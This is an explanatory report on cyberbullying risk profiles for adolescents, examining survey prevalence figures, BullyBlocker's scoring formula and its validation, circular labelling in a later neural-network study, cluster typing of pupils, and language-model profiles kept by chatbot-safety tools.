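# Profiling young people for cyberbullying risk: how the profiles are made and whether they are fair

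## What cyberbullying risk profiles are

A cyberbullying risk profile is a record of one child's attributes, such as age, gender, self-esteem and past victimisation, which a formula turns into a score or a category. The score represents the child's chance of being involved in cyberbullying as a target, an aggressor or both. Researchers and app makers have built several of these profiles, mostly for adolescents. People who work on bullying disagree about whether adults should apply them to individual minors.

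In an invented example, a father installs an app because he is worried about his 13-year-old daughter, who changed schools last autumn. He links it to her social media account and answers a few questions about her age, her gender and whether other pupils have bullied her before. The app gives her a risk score of 70 out of 100, marked "high", although as far as anyone knows, nobody has sent her a cruel message this week. He has to decide whether to talk to her, read her messages, ring the school or leave things alone. BullyBlocker, a research app for parents, produces a score of broadly this kind. Whether it is fair to give the girl such a score depends on what it measures and how often it is wrong.

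### What counts as cyberbullying

Researchers have no agreed definition of cyberbullying. According to *Umbrella review of meta-analyses on the risk factors, protective factors, consequences* (Kasturiratna, Hartanto and colleagues, 2024), which brings together 56 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of earlier studies), they agree that it is aggression towards a person or a group through electronic media. They disagree about three features carried over from the study of schoolyard bullying, namely repetition, intent and an imbalance of power.

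Repetition is the hardest part of the definition of bullying to apply online. A boy may post a humiliating photograph once, while forty classmates forward it for a month. A working group set up by UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, and the World Anti-Bullying Forum addressed this in the UNESCO Chair on Bullying and Cyberbullying's *School Bullying, An Inclusive Definition* (2024). Under its definition, a single harmful post can be bullying if others are highly likely to share it, whereas a single offline incident is not necessarily bullying.

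Intent is hard to judge because a text message carries no tone of voice, so the recipient may see an attack where the sender meant a joke. The working group adds that some pupils join in out of loyalty to their friends, without particularly wanting to hurt the target. Other definitions require intent but not repetition. The one in United Nations in Indonesia's *Cyberbullying* covers the deliberate sending or sharing of harmful content, even if it happens only once.

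Experts disagree about the role of power. Kasturiratna and colleagues argue that cyberbullying does not always need an imbalance of power, since anonymity lets people who would never bully face to face do so online. The working group, which calls bullying "a damaging social process", keeps the imbalance but attributes it to social and institutional norms, including prejudice about disability or sexual orientation, rather than to one pupil's strength over another. A risk profile that records only a child's traits leaves out the norms of her school.

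Computer scientists often use a narrower definition than any of these. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media*, found that many computing studies label single posts as offensive or toxic and treat the result as cyberbullying, although repetition is what most clearly separates cyberbullying from other abuse. Software that learns from such labels may flag a swear word between friends and miss weeks of silent exclusion from a group chat. From here on, cyberbullying means aggression towards a person through electronic media, usually repeated or lasting, which is the sense that fits most of the research.

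A child can be involved in cyberbullying as a victim, a perpetrator, or a bully-victim, who is both. Some papers, such as *The Role of Parenting Styles and Empathy in the Perpetration of Cyberbullying*, also include bystanders, but risk profiles seldom try to predict that role.

### How common it is

Ma, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Prevalence and Related Factors of Cyberbullying–Victimization among Adolescents*, collected valid questionnaires from 12,770 pupils at seven schools in the Chinese city of Yixing in spring 2019. Over the previous year, 12.2% reported being victims only, 0.9% perpetrators only and 2.9% both. The other 84% reported no involvement. Of the 485 pupils who admitted cyberbullying someone, 370, or about three in four, were also victims. A profile that sorted pupils into either bullies or victims would therefore misdescribe most of the bullies in this survey.

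According to UNESCO, roughly one in ten learners worldwide have experienced cyberbullying, though the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. It accompanied a technical paper of 26 October 2026, which EconoTimes' *UNESCO Calls for School Safety Plans to Address Cyberbullying* (2026) reported, and UNESCO repeated it on 5 November, according to allAfrica's *UNESCO Demands Stronger School Safeguards As Bullying Affects One in Three Learners* (2026). UNESCO's *Behind the numbers* (2019) had already given a figure of "around one in ten", when comparable data on cyberbullying existed only for Europe and North America. In Canada and Europe, 10.1% of pupils had experienced it through messages and 8.2% through pictures.

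Other surveys give figures well above and well below that. A World Health Organization study of 11-, 13- and 15-year-olds in 44 countries and regions in 2021–22 found that 15% of boys and 16% of girls had experienced cyberbullying at least once or twice in the past couple of months. The rates were 12% and 13% in 2018, according to the University of Glasgow's *One in six school-aged children experiences cyberbullying, finds new WHO/Europe study*. In the 2021–22 study, 12% said they had cyberbullied others, about three times the share in Yixing. UNESCO's 2019 report lists surveys of children's online lives with figures ranging from 6% of 9- to 16-year-olds in the European Union to 77% of 13- to 17-year-old internet users in Argentina.

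Argentine teenagers are unlikely to be thirteen times as cruel as European ones. Much of the gap comes from the questions:

- **Threshold and time window.** Ma and colleagues describe cyberbullying as deliberate and sustained, yet their survey counted a pupil as involved after one incident in a year. A survey that asks about the past two months will miss incidents that a survey of the past year picks up, and a survey that asks about a whole lifetime will find more still.
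- **Wording.** The Argentine survey asked about "online hurtful behaviour", a wider net than cyberbullying.
- **Who gets the question.** Bowerman (2025), in *Addressing Cyberbullying in Schools*, quotes official US figures for 2021–22: 19% of pupils aged 12 to 18 reported bullying during school, and 22% of *those* said that it happened online or by text. That comes to about 4% of all pupils, and it leaves out anyone whose only bullying happened online and who therefore answered no to the first question. By contrast, Kasturiratna and colleagues cite research in which nearly half of US adolescents had met at least one instance of cyberbullying.
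- **Who answers.** The one-in-three figure in UNICEF's *More than a third of young people in 30 countries* (2019) comes from an anonymous poll on a youth messaging platform. People who have suffered online bullying may be readier than others to take part in a poll about it.

The father's app relies on an assumed figure for how common cyberbullying is among girls like his daughter. That figure could be 4% or 40%, depending on which survey the app's makers chose.

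### Traits, behaviour and circumstances

Profiles use three kinds of attributes, and the dispute over fairness is largely about the differences between them. Static attributes are traits or past facts that the child cannot change or that change slowly, such as gender, ethnicity, past victimisation or a recorded history of low self-esteem. Behaviour is what the child does, such as how long she spends online or what she posts. Circumstances are the conditions around her that are mostly created by other people, such as how her school handles complaints.

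Ma and colleagues built a model for the bully-victim role that combines a static attribute (being male), behaviour (smoking, drinking, constant use of social apps and a taste for battle games) and circumstances (having two parents who work in another town, conflict at home and punitive parenting). The model adds these factors up on one scale, so two pupils can have the same score even if one could change most of the factors behind it and the other could change none. Past victimisation is hard to classify because the child cannot change it, but it results from what other children did.

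A profile can be based on online activity rather than static attributes such as sex. In the Brazilian study *Development and validation of a scale of cyberbullying and online aggressive conduct*, researchers sorted 642 adolescents into a cyberbullying-risk group (29.9%) and a non-risk group. The groups did not differ significantly in sex, school stage or parents' education, but they did differ in online activity, most of all in smartphone use.

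A risk factor is anything associated with a higher rate of an outcome, whether or not it causes that outcome. Smoking, for example, is associated with bully-victim status among pupils in Yixing. Ma and colleagues suggest that smoking may mark a pupil as troublesome, so that he loses friends, goes online for comfort and runs into trouble there. But family conflict could drive both the smoking and the cyberbullying, and a single questionnaire cannot separate the two explanations. The direction of cause can also be unclear. Kasturiratna and colleagues report that depression and anxiety make victimisation more likely and that victimisation then makes them worse, so low mood in a profile may be a warning sign, a consequence, or both. A factor that is not a cause can still help an adult find the right child, but changing it may not protect that child.

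Predicting abuse before it happens is also different from detecting abuse under way, for example by finding threats in a conversation. The incubation stage, as Huang and colleagues call it, falls between the two. In this stage, hostile attention starts to gather around one person through sarcasm, exclusion or repeated small digs. Software could give early warning at this point, mainly by analysing how people are treating each other.

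Published studies do not always distinguish predicting cyberbullying involvement from identifying pupils who have already been involved. Ma and colleagues call their model predictive, but the pupils reported their traits and their experiences of the past twelve months on the same form, so the model estimates which pupils have already been bully-victims. To show that it can predict involvement, researchers would have to record pupils' traits first and later count who became involved.

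### How to read a score

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. If past bullying and later cyberbullying correlate at 0.3, past bullying accounts for 9% of the variation in later cyberbullying.

A flag is a decision to treat one child as at risk because her score passes a threshold, whereas correlations describe groups. A made-up school of 1,000 pupils helps explain the terms for judging flags. In this school, 100 pupils will be involved in cyberbullying next year, so the base rate (how common the outcome is) is 10%. The app flags 250 pupils.

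| | Will be involved | Will not be involved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 180 flagged pupils who would never have been involved are false positives, and the 30 involved pupils whom the app missed are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of involved pupils whom the app flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Specificity is the share of uninvolved pupils whom it does not flag, 720 of 900, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged pupils who are involved, 70 of 250, or 28%.

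Precision is the figure that matters for the father. If his daughter's score came from this app, "high" would mean that about 28 in 100 flagged children go on to be involved. That is nearly three times the rate for the school, but most flags would still be wrong. Her score of 70 out of 100 is a position on the app's scale, and it can be read as a probability only if the makers have checked it against what happened to children with that score.

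Precision also falls when the outcome is rare. Suppose the app looked only for bully-victims, at the Yixing rate of 2.9%, or 29 in every 1,000 pupils. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would catch about 20 of the 29 and wrongly flag about 194 other pupils, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the 29.

### Who would use a profile, and the three positions

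Parents are the obvious users of risk profiles, since an app can reach them without going through an institution. A school might use scores to decide which pupils see a counsellor. A platform could watch certain accounts more closely or limit who can contact them. Researchers usually use profiles to compare groups. A score that stays in a research dataset exposes a child to much less risk than one that reaches a head teacher.

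Most published systems are prototypes. One South African app, described in *The Response of Social Crime Prevention Police to Cyberbullying Perpetrated by Youth*, asked learners to name bullies and victims, including themselves, and used the answers to assign everyone a role. In a trial with 79 learners in two grades, the app placed 60 of them, or 76%, in one of the three involved roles, compared with 16% of pupils in Yixing. Small trials that ask different questions can produce very different rates, and a school that received such a list would have few learners left to treat as uninvolved. The Yixing model used data from far more pupils, but Ma and colleagues checked it only by resampling the same pupils from the same seven schools.

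People who want to reduce cyberbullying can take one of three positions on risk profiling. The first is that adults should estimate each child's risk and offer early help to those with the highest scores. The second is that adults should act on what someone has sent, suffered or reported, whatever the traits of the children involved. The third is that every pupil should get the same teaching, safeguards and ways to report abuse. UNESCO's *Safe to learn and thrive* (2024) takes a similar position to the third, calling for education systems to make preventing violence part of their ordinary work.

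## How a risk profile is computed

BullyBlocker is the easiest risk profile to examine because its makers published the weight of every attribute. *BullyBlocker* (Silva, Hall and Rich, 2018) describes a phone app that the three built at Arizona State University and released free in Apple's App Store. A parent uses it to monitor one adolescent's Facebook account. The app shows a "Bullying Rank" from 0 to 100, meant to estimate the probability that someone is cyberbullying the adolescent. Ranks up to 33 count as low risk, 34 to 66 as moderate, and 67 or more as severe.

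Two quantities, each between 0 and 1, make up the rank:

BR = 50 × WS + 50 × VF

WS ("warning signs") depends on how many insults other people have posted to the adolescent. VF ("vulnerability factors") depends on the adolescent's traits and circumstances, so an adolescent can get up to 50 points even if no one has posted anything to them.

### Where the data come from

The parent first enters the adolescent's Facebook login, which raises questions of consent that a later section covers. The app then downloads what other people wrote on the adolescent's wall and under her photographs and videos over the past 90 days, leaving out her own posts. Facebook did not give outside apps access to private messages, so bullying in a group chat would not change her rank. The app also takes her age, gender, home location and schools from her profile page, and uses her gender and the "interested in" field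 to infer whether she is LGBTQ.

The rest comes from a short survey that the parent fills in. It covers the child's race and ethnicity, her daily hours online, whether and how recently others have bullied her, and two groups of problems that psychologists distinguish. Internalising problems are distress turned inward, here depression, anxiety and low self-esteem. Externalising problems are behaviour directed outward, here trouble with school discipline and substance use. Parents see these two groups labelled "Mental health history" and "Past disciplinary issues".

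The survey can record only what the parent knows. Silva and colleagues point out that well over half of young people do not tell their parents about cyberbullying. Past bullying has the largest weight of any factor, so a girl who hid last month's bullying from her father would rank up to 12 points lower than if she had told him.

### The ten vulnerability factors

Most of the weights are correlations from meta-analyses. Silva and colleagues used two meta-analyses of factors linked to being a victim of cyberbullying, Kowalski and colleagues (2014) and Guo (2016), for past bullying, internalising problems, externalising problems and age. They used only Kowalski's for internet use, only Guo's for gender and race, and a third meta-analysis, by Fedewa and Ahn (2011), for sexual orientation. They found no meta-analysis for a recent change of school or neighbourhood, so they used their own estimates.

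| Factor | When it counts | Weight | Most it can add to the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past bullying | In the last month, 1–2 months ago, or earlier | 0.42 | 12.0 |
| Sexual orientation | LGBTQ | 0.29 | 8.3 |
| Internalising problems | Depression, anxiety, low self-esteem | 0.28 | 8.0 |
| Externalising problems | Disciplinary issues, substance use | 0.21 | 6.0 |
| Daily internet use | Four ranges, from under 1 hour to over 6 | 0.17 | 4.9 |
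| Gender | Female | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| New school | Days since the change | 0.10 | 2.9 |
| New neighbourhood | Days since the move | 0.10 | 2.9 |
| Age | 11 to 16 | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| Race or ethnicity | Non-white or Hispanic | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The weights add up to 1.75. Each factor has a value between 0 and 1. The app multiplies the value by the weight, adds up the ten products and divides by 1.75:

VF = (sum of value × weight) ÷ 1.75

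Gender, age, race and sexual orientation each have a value of either 0 or 1, so a girl gets 1 for gender and a boy gets 0. The other factors can take values in between. The value for past bullying depends on how recent it was, and the value for internalising problems depends on how many of the three problems the parent ticks. A change of school has the value 1 on the first day and then falls according to 1 − (d/T)⁴, where d is the number of days since the change and T is the point at which the app stops counting it. The fourth power keeps the value high for a long time, so it is still 0.94 halfway to T.

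Each correlation treats one factor on its own, but past bullying and depression overlap, so adding up the correlations counts the overlap twice. Statisticians would normally fit all ten weights together on one group of children, so that each weight reflected what its factor added to the other nine. That requires data on all ten factors and on messages for the same children, which the BullyBlocker team found hard to get.

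The app may give sexual orientation too much weight. Fedewa and Ahn reported that the odds of being a victim were 2.24 times as high for gay, lesbian and bisexual teenagers as for heterosexual ones (an odds ratio of 2.24). Silva and colleagues converted this into a correlation of 0.29, which made it the second-heaviest factor in the app. Such conversions rest on assumptions and can give a much larger figure than the ordinary correlation in a school. Suppose that one pupil in ten is gay, lesbian or bisexual, and that 10% of the other pupils are victims. An odds ratio of 2.24 then implies that about 20% of the gay, lesbian and bisexual pupils are victims, and the ordinary correlation across the school is about 0.10. With that weight, the factor would add about 3 points to a child's rank instead of 8.

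The formula also leaves out the base rate of cyberbullying. A girl with all ten factors at full value gets 50 points whether cyberbullying affects 4% or 40% of the pupils at her school. A child with none of the factors and no insults gets 0, although such a child is still at some risk.

### Counting insults

The app finds insults by comparing each post and comment with a dictionary of insulting words and their common variations. Every match counts the same, whoever wrote it and whatever they meant, so friendly swearing raises the rank. The app misses hurtful messages that contain no word from the dictionary, such as "nobody wants you there on Saturday".

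The app then works out the average number of insults per day over the 90 days, n, and converts it into a value between 0 and 1:

WS = n^1.6 ÷ (n^1.6 + 10)

The formula in the 2018 paper has a stray second exponent in the denominator, which would make WS fall towards zero as the number of insults increased. Silva and colleagues intended WS to rise and then level off at around 30 insults a day, as it does in the curve they plotted. The version above produces that shape.

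| Average insults per day | Points added to the rank |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 28.4 |
| 7 | 34.6 |
| 10 | 40.0 |
| 30 | 47.9 |

Silva and colleagues wanted the first insults to count more than later ones, and they do count more than the thirtieth or the eightieth. But they give no source for the 1.6 or the 10, and using a daily average over three months has a large effect at the low end. One insult a week adds only 0.2 points. Forty insults in a single evening average 0.44 a day over 90 days and raise a girl's rank by 1.3 points, so the app hardly responds to a pile-on, although it does respond to a steady stream of abuse.

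### Two children, worked through

Consider a 13-year-old girl who is LGBTQ. Other pupils bullied her within the last month, she is online for more than six hours a day, and her father ticks depression, anxiety and low self-esteem. Nobody has insulted her on Facebook. Assuming that each of these factors has its full value, her weights add up as follows:

0.04 (age) + 0.12 (gender) + 0.42 (past bullying) + 0.17 (internet use) + 0.28 (internalising problems) + 0.29 (sexual orientation) = 1.32

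Dividing the sum of her weights by 1.75 gives a VF of 0.754, and multiplying that by 50, half the scale, gives 37.7. The app would show 38, "moderate risk". If she were not LGBTQ, or had left the "interested in" field blank, her weights would add up to 1.03 and her rank would be 29, "low risk".

A 17-year-old white boy with none of the ten factors has a VF of 0. To reach "moderate" he needs 34 points from insults alone, which takes about seven insults a day, or some 630 over the 90 days. His rank would then be about 35, still below that of the girl whom nobody has insulted. He could never reach "severe", because WS approaches 1 without reaching it, which keeps his rank below 50 however many people abuse him. The girl would reach "severe" at between five and six insults a day.

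There is a case for this design, because much cyberbullying happens where the app cannot see it, and a child's history may be the best available clue to what is going on in private messages. The results page also shows the number of insulting posts and comments and the number of possible bullies, so an attentive father could work out that his daughter's 38 contains no insults. But the headline figure adds together two different things, the abuse this child receives and the higher rate of abuse among children like her. If the invented father whose daughter scored 70 had used BullyBlocker, her traits alone could not have produced that figure, since they add at most 50 points. She would also have had to receive an average of more than three insults a day.

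The app also uses the profile to choose advice. It ranks websites and hotlines by the factors it has recorded, so the parent of a Hispanic adolescent with a history of substance use sees links on drugs and racist bullying first. This ranking needs no threshold, and a mistake in it results in little more than an irrelevant link.

### How the makers tested it

Traits made up less than half of the score in an earlier version. *Towards the Identification of Cyberbullying in Social Networking Sites*, an earlier poster about the project by Silva, Rich and Hall, gave insults 75 points and traits 25. The traits were a new school, a new neighbourhood and a combined factor for age and gender, all with equal weight. In that version, a child without insults always stayed in the "low" band.

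For the 2018 version, the team tested different splits on 400 synthetic users. A program generated their profiles, spreading most attributes evenly over the possible values, so that girls and boys, or users with and without depression, were about equally common. Half of the users had a history of bullying. The messages they received were real. The team collected 4.7 million tweets over one week in September 2017 by searching for words such as "loser" and "fat", used a classifier to help pick out 15,000, and had trained annotators sort them. That left 3,647 bullying tweets and 11,347 normal ones. The team also added 100 genuine sequences of cyberbullying messages from news reports and other sources. Each synthetic user received about 100 messages over 90 days, a random mix of these tweets and sequences.

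Eight members of the research team then rated the users' probability of cyberbullying from 0 to 100. Two people rated each user, and a third stepped in if the two had put the user in different risk bands. The raters could see the whole profile and a flag on every bullying message. The app's rank differed from the average human rating by a mean of 18.4 points. The gap was under 20 points in 60% of cases and under 10 in 33%.

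The raters differed from each other by about as much as the app differed from the team. Two people who rated the same user came within 20 points of each other 57% of the time and within 10 points 35% of the time, on a scale where each band is only 33 points wide. Silva and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of how subjective the task is. For comparison, if the ratings had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, a rule that gave every user 50 would have been wrong by 25 points on average.

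The team gave insults and traits equal shares because that split had the smallest average error. Nearby splits were only slightly worse. The error was 19.0 points with 60 for insults and 40 for traits, which is 0.6 points more than with equal shares, and 18.9 with the shares reversed. Even so, the choice of split can change an individual child's band. With the 60–40 split, the LGBTQ girl in the example would have ranked 30 and been in the "low" band instead of "moderate".

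The test probably could not show how to weight insults against traits. The paper's text defines n as a daily average, so a user with 100 messages in 90 days could average at most 1.1 insults a day, worth about 5 of the 50 points. The paper's diagram instead defines n as the total number of insults, so any user with 20 recognised insults would already have 46 points. Under either definition, the insult half of the score varied little among most of the test users, and changing the split mainly moved everybody's rank up or down. The best split may simply be the one whose average came closest to the average rating.

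The larger limit is that the users were invented. The program assigned traits without regard to messages, so a depressed user was no more likely than any other to receive abuse. Agreement with the raters shows that the formula resembles the judgement of people who saw the same profile and worked on the same project. This dataset could not be used to determine whether depressed children, girls or newcomers are in fact victims more often.

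### A model that learned its own formula

Prama, Amrin and colleagues (2025) later trained a neural network on what appears to be the same dataset and reported an accuracy of 98% in *AI-Enabled User-Specific Cyberbullying Severity Detection with Explainability*. They wanted software that would take the victim into account when judging how severe a comment was, which is reasonable, since the same insult may hurt a depressed child more. The network's judgments depend on how they decided which comments were severe, because it learns to reproduce the labels it is given.

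Prama and colleagues computed the severity of each comment instead of having people judge it. They added up a polarity score (how negative a standard sentiment program rates the comment), a semantic score (how close the comment is to a list of bullying words) and a vulnerability score for the person who received it. They rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1 and divided it into "not bullying", "mild" and "severe" at about one third and two thirds. The vulnerability score uses seven of BullyBlocker's ten factors with the same weights, leaving out sexual orientation and the two factors about moving.

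The label therefore depends partly on the recipient's traits. If the vulnerability score runs from 0 to 1, as in BullyBlocker, a boy with none of the factors has 0, while a 13-year-old girl with recent bullying, heavy internet use and all three internalising problems has 0.82 (1.03 ÷ 1.26). Even if the other two parts of the total span their full ranges, this difference moves the final score by about 0.20. A comment that scores 0.20 ("not bullying") when sent to the boy would score about 0.40 ("mild bullying") when sent to the girl.

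Prama and colleagues then trained the network on 146 inputs, mostly numerical representations of the comment's words, topics and emotional tone. Nine of the inputs described the recipient and included gender, race, depression and low self-esteem. The network was right 77% of the time with the comment's words alone, 89% with the recipient's attributes added, and 98% with all the inputs. The team took the improvement as evidence that a victim's circumstances matter for detecting cyberbullying. But the formula that produced the labels already used those attributes, so adding them would have improved the result even if they had no real connection to cyberbullying.

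The same circularity affects the paper's findings about children. Prama and colleagues conclude that victims from certain racial and gender groups are targeted more often, and that victims have higher rates of depression, disciplinary problems and low self-esteem. They describe the data as coming from Facebook through users' logins. The BullyBlocker app collects data that way, but its makers produced their test data differently. The dataset in the 2025 paper has 400 adolescents with about 100 messages each over 90 days, and the same split of bullying histories, half with none and a sixth in each of three periods. Its sample messages contain shortened Twitter links, and one of those labelled "severe bullying" is a complaint about Donald Trump. These details all fit the synthetic users of 2018, whose race and gender a program assigned evenly.

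To see which inputs the network relied on, the team used SHAP, a method that credits each input with a share of a prediction. The text of the comment came first, and race was among the most influential of the other inputs. This is odd because race has a weight of 0.02 in the formula, the smallest of the seven, and on the full range it would shift a comment's score by about 0.004. Prama and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. The network may have used race to help recognize individual profiles, since there were only 400 and each recurred about a hundred times. Or the way the team turned racial categories into numbers may have given them undue influence. Either way, the ranking describes how the network made its predictions and is not evidence that race drives cyberbullying.

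The team plans a browser extension that would warn guardians of cyberbullying in real time. Someone would first need to collect labels that do not depend on the formula, for example by asking recipients how much each comment upset them.

### Sorting pupils into types

Instead of borrowing weights, researchers can estimate them by fitting a model to pupils' own answers, as Ma and colleagues did in Yixing. They can also do without weights and look for groups of pupils who answered alike. In cluster analysis, each pupil becomes a point whose position depends on their scores on several questionnaires. A program groups points that lie close together and keeps the groups as far apart as it can. The researchers then name each group based on its average scores.

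Muthukrishnan, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster profiles of high school students in cyber bullying, cyber victimization, aggression*, sorted 812 pupils at state and private secondary schools in Selangor, Malaysia, into three types based on cyberbullying, victimisation, aggression and ways of coping. Pupils of the first type had high victimisation and were aggressive and depressed. The other two types showed little of any of these, but one coped actively and the other scored low on coping too. After forming the types, the team found that age and time on social media were related to type. Pupils of the first type who spent more than four hours a day on social media were the worst affected. Gender was not related to type, whereas BullyBlocker adds 3.4 points for being a girl.

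Unlike a score, a type of this kind can show that victimisation, aggression and depression occur together in the same pupils, which separate correlations would not reveal. It can also suggest different help for different groups, such as teaching coping skills to pupils who have had little trouble so far but score low on coping. But, like the Yixing model, it identifies pupils who have already reported trouble rather than forecasting it, since victimisation was one of the measures used to form the clusters. The types also depend on the sample and the questionnaires, so with other measures or at other schools the program might well have found two groups or five. A pupil near the boundary between two clusters gets the same label as one at the centre of its cluster.

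### Profiles that a language model keeps

The answers in BullyBlocker's parent survey go out of date. Since 2025, researchers have worked on systems in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, builds a profile of a person from conversation and revises it as the conversation goes on. *SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example for adolescents. It is meant to make chatbots safer for teenagers, not to predict cyberbullying, but it shows how such a profile would work.

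SaplingGuard sits between the teenager and the chatbot. Each time the teenager sends a message, a first language model reads it together with the earlier conversation and the existing profile, then updates the profile. The stable fields are age, gender, school level, academic performance, family environment, the influence of friends, interests and five broad personality traits. The dynamic fields include the present topic, the dominant emotion and how the teenager is coping with it. The model rewrites the dynamic fields at every turn. It stores each stable field with a confidence score and changes it only if a new inference has a higher score. The model is instructed to give what the teenager states priority over what the teenager implies, and to leave a field as "unknown" if there is no evidence.

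A second model uses the profile to check for risks against a list of 36 rules on matters such as extreme dieting, family conflict and self-harm. A search program scores each rule for its similarity to the message (65% of the score) and to the profile (35%), then passes the best matches, up to five, to the second model, which decides which apply. If any do, a third model rewrites the teenager's request and adds guidance before it reaches the chatbot.

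Tan and colleagues tested the system on 276 scripted conversations of three turns each, with ten invented starting profiles. One described a 15-year-old girl who was struggling at school, came from a family in conflict and was easily influenced by her friends. Across nine chatbots, the system reduced the share of harmful replies from 17.1% to 5.3%, but the profile accounted for only a small part of that reduction. With Llama-3.1-70B, for example, the share fell from about 18.4% to 5.3% with the full system and to 6.6% without the profile. The profile helped mainly in the third turn, where the share was 3.9% with it and 7.6% without it, which suggests that a profile becomes more useful as a conversation grows longer.

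The experiment measured the safety of the replies but did not check whether a profile was true of a real teenager. The rule for stable fields could also make mistakes persist. If the model misreads a joke about a girl's parents and records "conflicted family" with high confidence, a later, less confident inference that the family gets on well will not replace it. In a chatbot, the result may be an oddly careful answer. If a school used the same profile to estimate the girl's risk of cyberbullying, the error would carry over from one assessment to the next.

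By early December 2026 no published system seemed to have used a continuously updated profile of this kind for cyberbullying. Chatbot-safety tools would need substantial changes before they could use one. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined the category definitions in 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks, several of them made for children. Of the 144 categories that they could classify, 104 concerned what the chatbot says, 25 what the user intends, and only 15 the user's state. None covered harm that another person is doing to the child, such as bullying by classmates. Research on cyberbullying has mostly taken a different approach. In the work that Huang and colleagues survey, modelling users means mapping who attacks whom, identifying victims, instigators and bystanders, and detecting automated accounts. This work analyses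 incidents or networks and keeps no lasting file on one child's personality.

The closest example is an experiment by Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), reported in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*. Eighty adolescents from a study of depression and suicide risk donated their private Instagram messages and filled in questionnaires about the past month. One questionnaire, which 73 of them completed, asked about negative experiences with peers on social media, including hostility, exclusion, rumours and impersonation. Ten language models tried to predict the answers from messages sent in the same period. In one version, a model first summarised the 25 most promising conversations under fixed headings for arguments and exclusion, help and comfort, remarks about identity, and hardships the adolescent had shared. In another, a model wrote phrases that teenagers might use about these experiences, and a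 search program looked for similar messages.

With the search method, predictions of negative peer experiences differed from the adolescents' reported scores by an average of about 8% of the scale, and 90% fell in the right quarter of it. But the correlation between predicted and reported scores was only 0.27, so the predictions accounted for about 7% of the variation between adolescents. A model can be close for nearly everyone by predicting few bad experiences, yet fail to identify which adolescents are having them. Condensing the messages into a profile raised the correlation slightly, from 0.17 to 0.23.

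The models did worst at predicting what the adolescents felt. For feeling supported, the correlation was slightly negative, because the models treated a friend's kind messages as proof that the recipient felt supported. For belonging and for comparing oneself with others, the correlations were close to zero or negative. Ding and colleagues used open-weight models that they could run on secure computers, and stronger models might find more of the relevant messages. But even a stronger model cannot detect a feeling that the messages do not contain. Self-esteem, part of BullyBlocker's third most heavily weighted factor, is such a feeling, and the surest way for an adult to learn about it is still to ask the child.

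## The case for identifying individual children at risk

Many bullied children do not tell an adult what is happening. People who favour risk profiles therefore argue that a parent or school that waits for a complaint will help too few children too late, and that adults can use children's histories and circumstances to decide whom to check on first. The BullyBlocker team and researchers who build prediction models for schools both make versions of this argument.

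### Children who tell no adult

Silva and colleagues state that well over half of young people keep cyberbullying from their parents, citing a website of bullying statistics. Better figures come from a 2021–22 survey by NCES, the statistics agency of the US Department of Education, which covered pupils aged 12 to 18 who reported bullying during school.

| Where the bullying happened | Share of bullied pupils | Someone told an adult | It hurt how they felt about themselves |
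|---|---|---|---|
| In person only | 78.3% | 44.4% | 24.1% |
| Online or by text only | 7.9% | 31.2% | 31.7% |
| Both | 13.8% | 51.6% | 48.4% |

Adults were least likely to hear about bullying that happened only online. But nearly two in three victims of online bullying were also bullied in person, and adults heard about more than half of those cases. When the two groups are weighted by their shares in NCES's *Crime & Safety Surveys*, adults heard about roughly 44% of online bullying cases overall, the same share as for bullying that happened only in person. Nobody told an adult about the other 56% or so.

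Surveys elsewhere also suggest that much bullying goes unreported. *Collisions and Perceptions of Cyberbullying* (2024) found that one in four adolescents aged 14 to 17 turned to nobody when they were cyberbullied. Parents who knew about an incident overestimated how often their children came to them for help. In England, the Department for Education's *Growing Up in the 2020s* (2026) reports the first results of a study that will follow 8,000 pupils through secondary school. Among the 12- and 13-year-olds who reported bullying of any kind, 31% said that school staff were aware of it, 33% said that staff were not and 36% were unsure, according to Teachers Talk Radio's *Are school staff aware when students are being bullied?* The Tes headline *Most students say school staff not aware of bullying* (2026) therefore overstates the finding.

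Some young people keep quiet about bullying because of what adults might do. In *Problematic and Harmful Social Media Use among Adolescents Receiving Intensive Psychiatric Care* (2024), adolescents said they were embarrassed and feared that reporting bullying would make it worse, get them into trouble or get their phone taken away. Adolescents in psychiatric care may differ from other pupils, but adults cannot assume that a child who says nothing is fine.

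The unreported cases are probably milder on average. In the NCES survey, someone told an adult in 49% of cases that involved both repetition and an imbalance of power, and in 32% of cases that involved neither. About half of the more serious cases still went unreported.

Children's under-reporting is a better argument for looking at messages than for scoring traits. The parent's answers supply 1.10 of the 1.75 points of weight in BullyBlocker's trait score (63%), so the trait half of the score is least informative in families where the child tells the parent least. A parent can learn something new from the count of insults, even though it is crude.

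### Harm and the chance to act early

Advocates also argue that waiting is harmful. In a British cohort, *Peer victimisation during adolescence and its impact on depression in early adulthood* (2015) linked victimisation reported at 13 to depression assessed by clinical interview at 18. Depending on the type of bullying, 24% to 51% of the 13-year-old victims had never told their parents.

Silva and colleagues also think that distress and victimisation probably feed each other, though they acknowledge that most of the data were collected at a single point in time and so cannot show which comes first. If they are right, early help could break the cycle by either treating the distress or stopping the bullying.

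Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Risk of Bullying Victimization among Primary and Secondary School Students*, followed pupils at 15 Chinese schools for a year. In November 2020, the pupils filled in questionnaires about their feelings, families, friends and teachers. A year later, 2,767 of them reported whether other pupils had bullied them. The team trained a model to predict the second set of answers from the first. The study did not separate cyberbullying from other school bullying.

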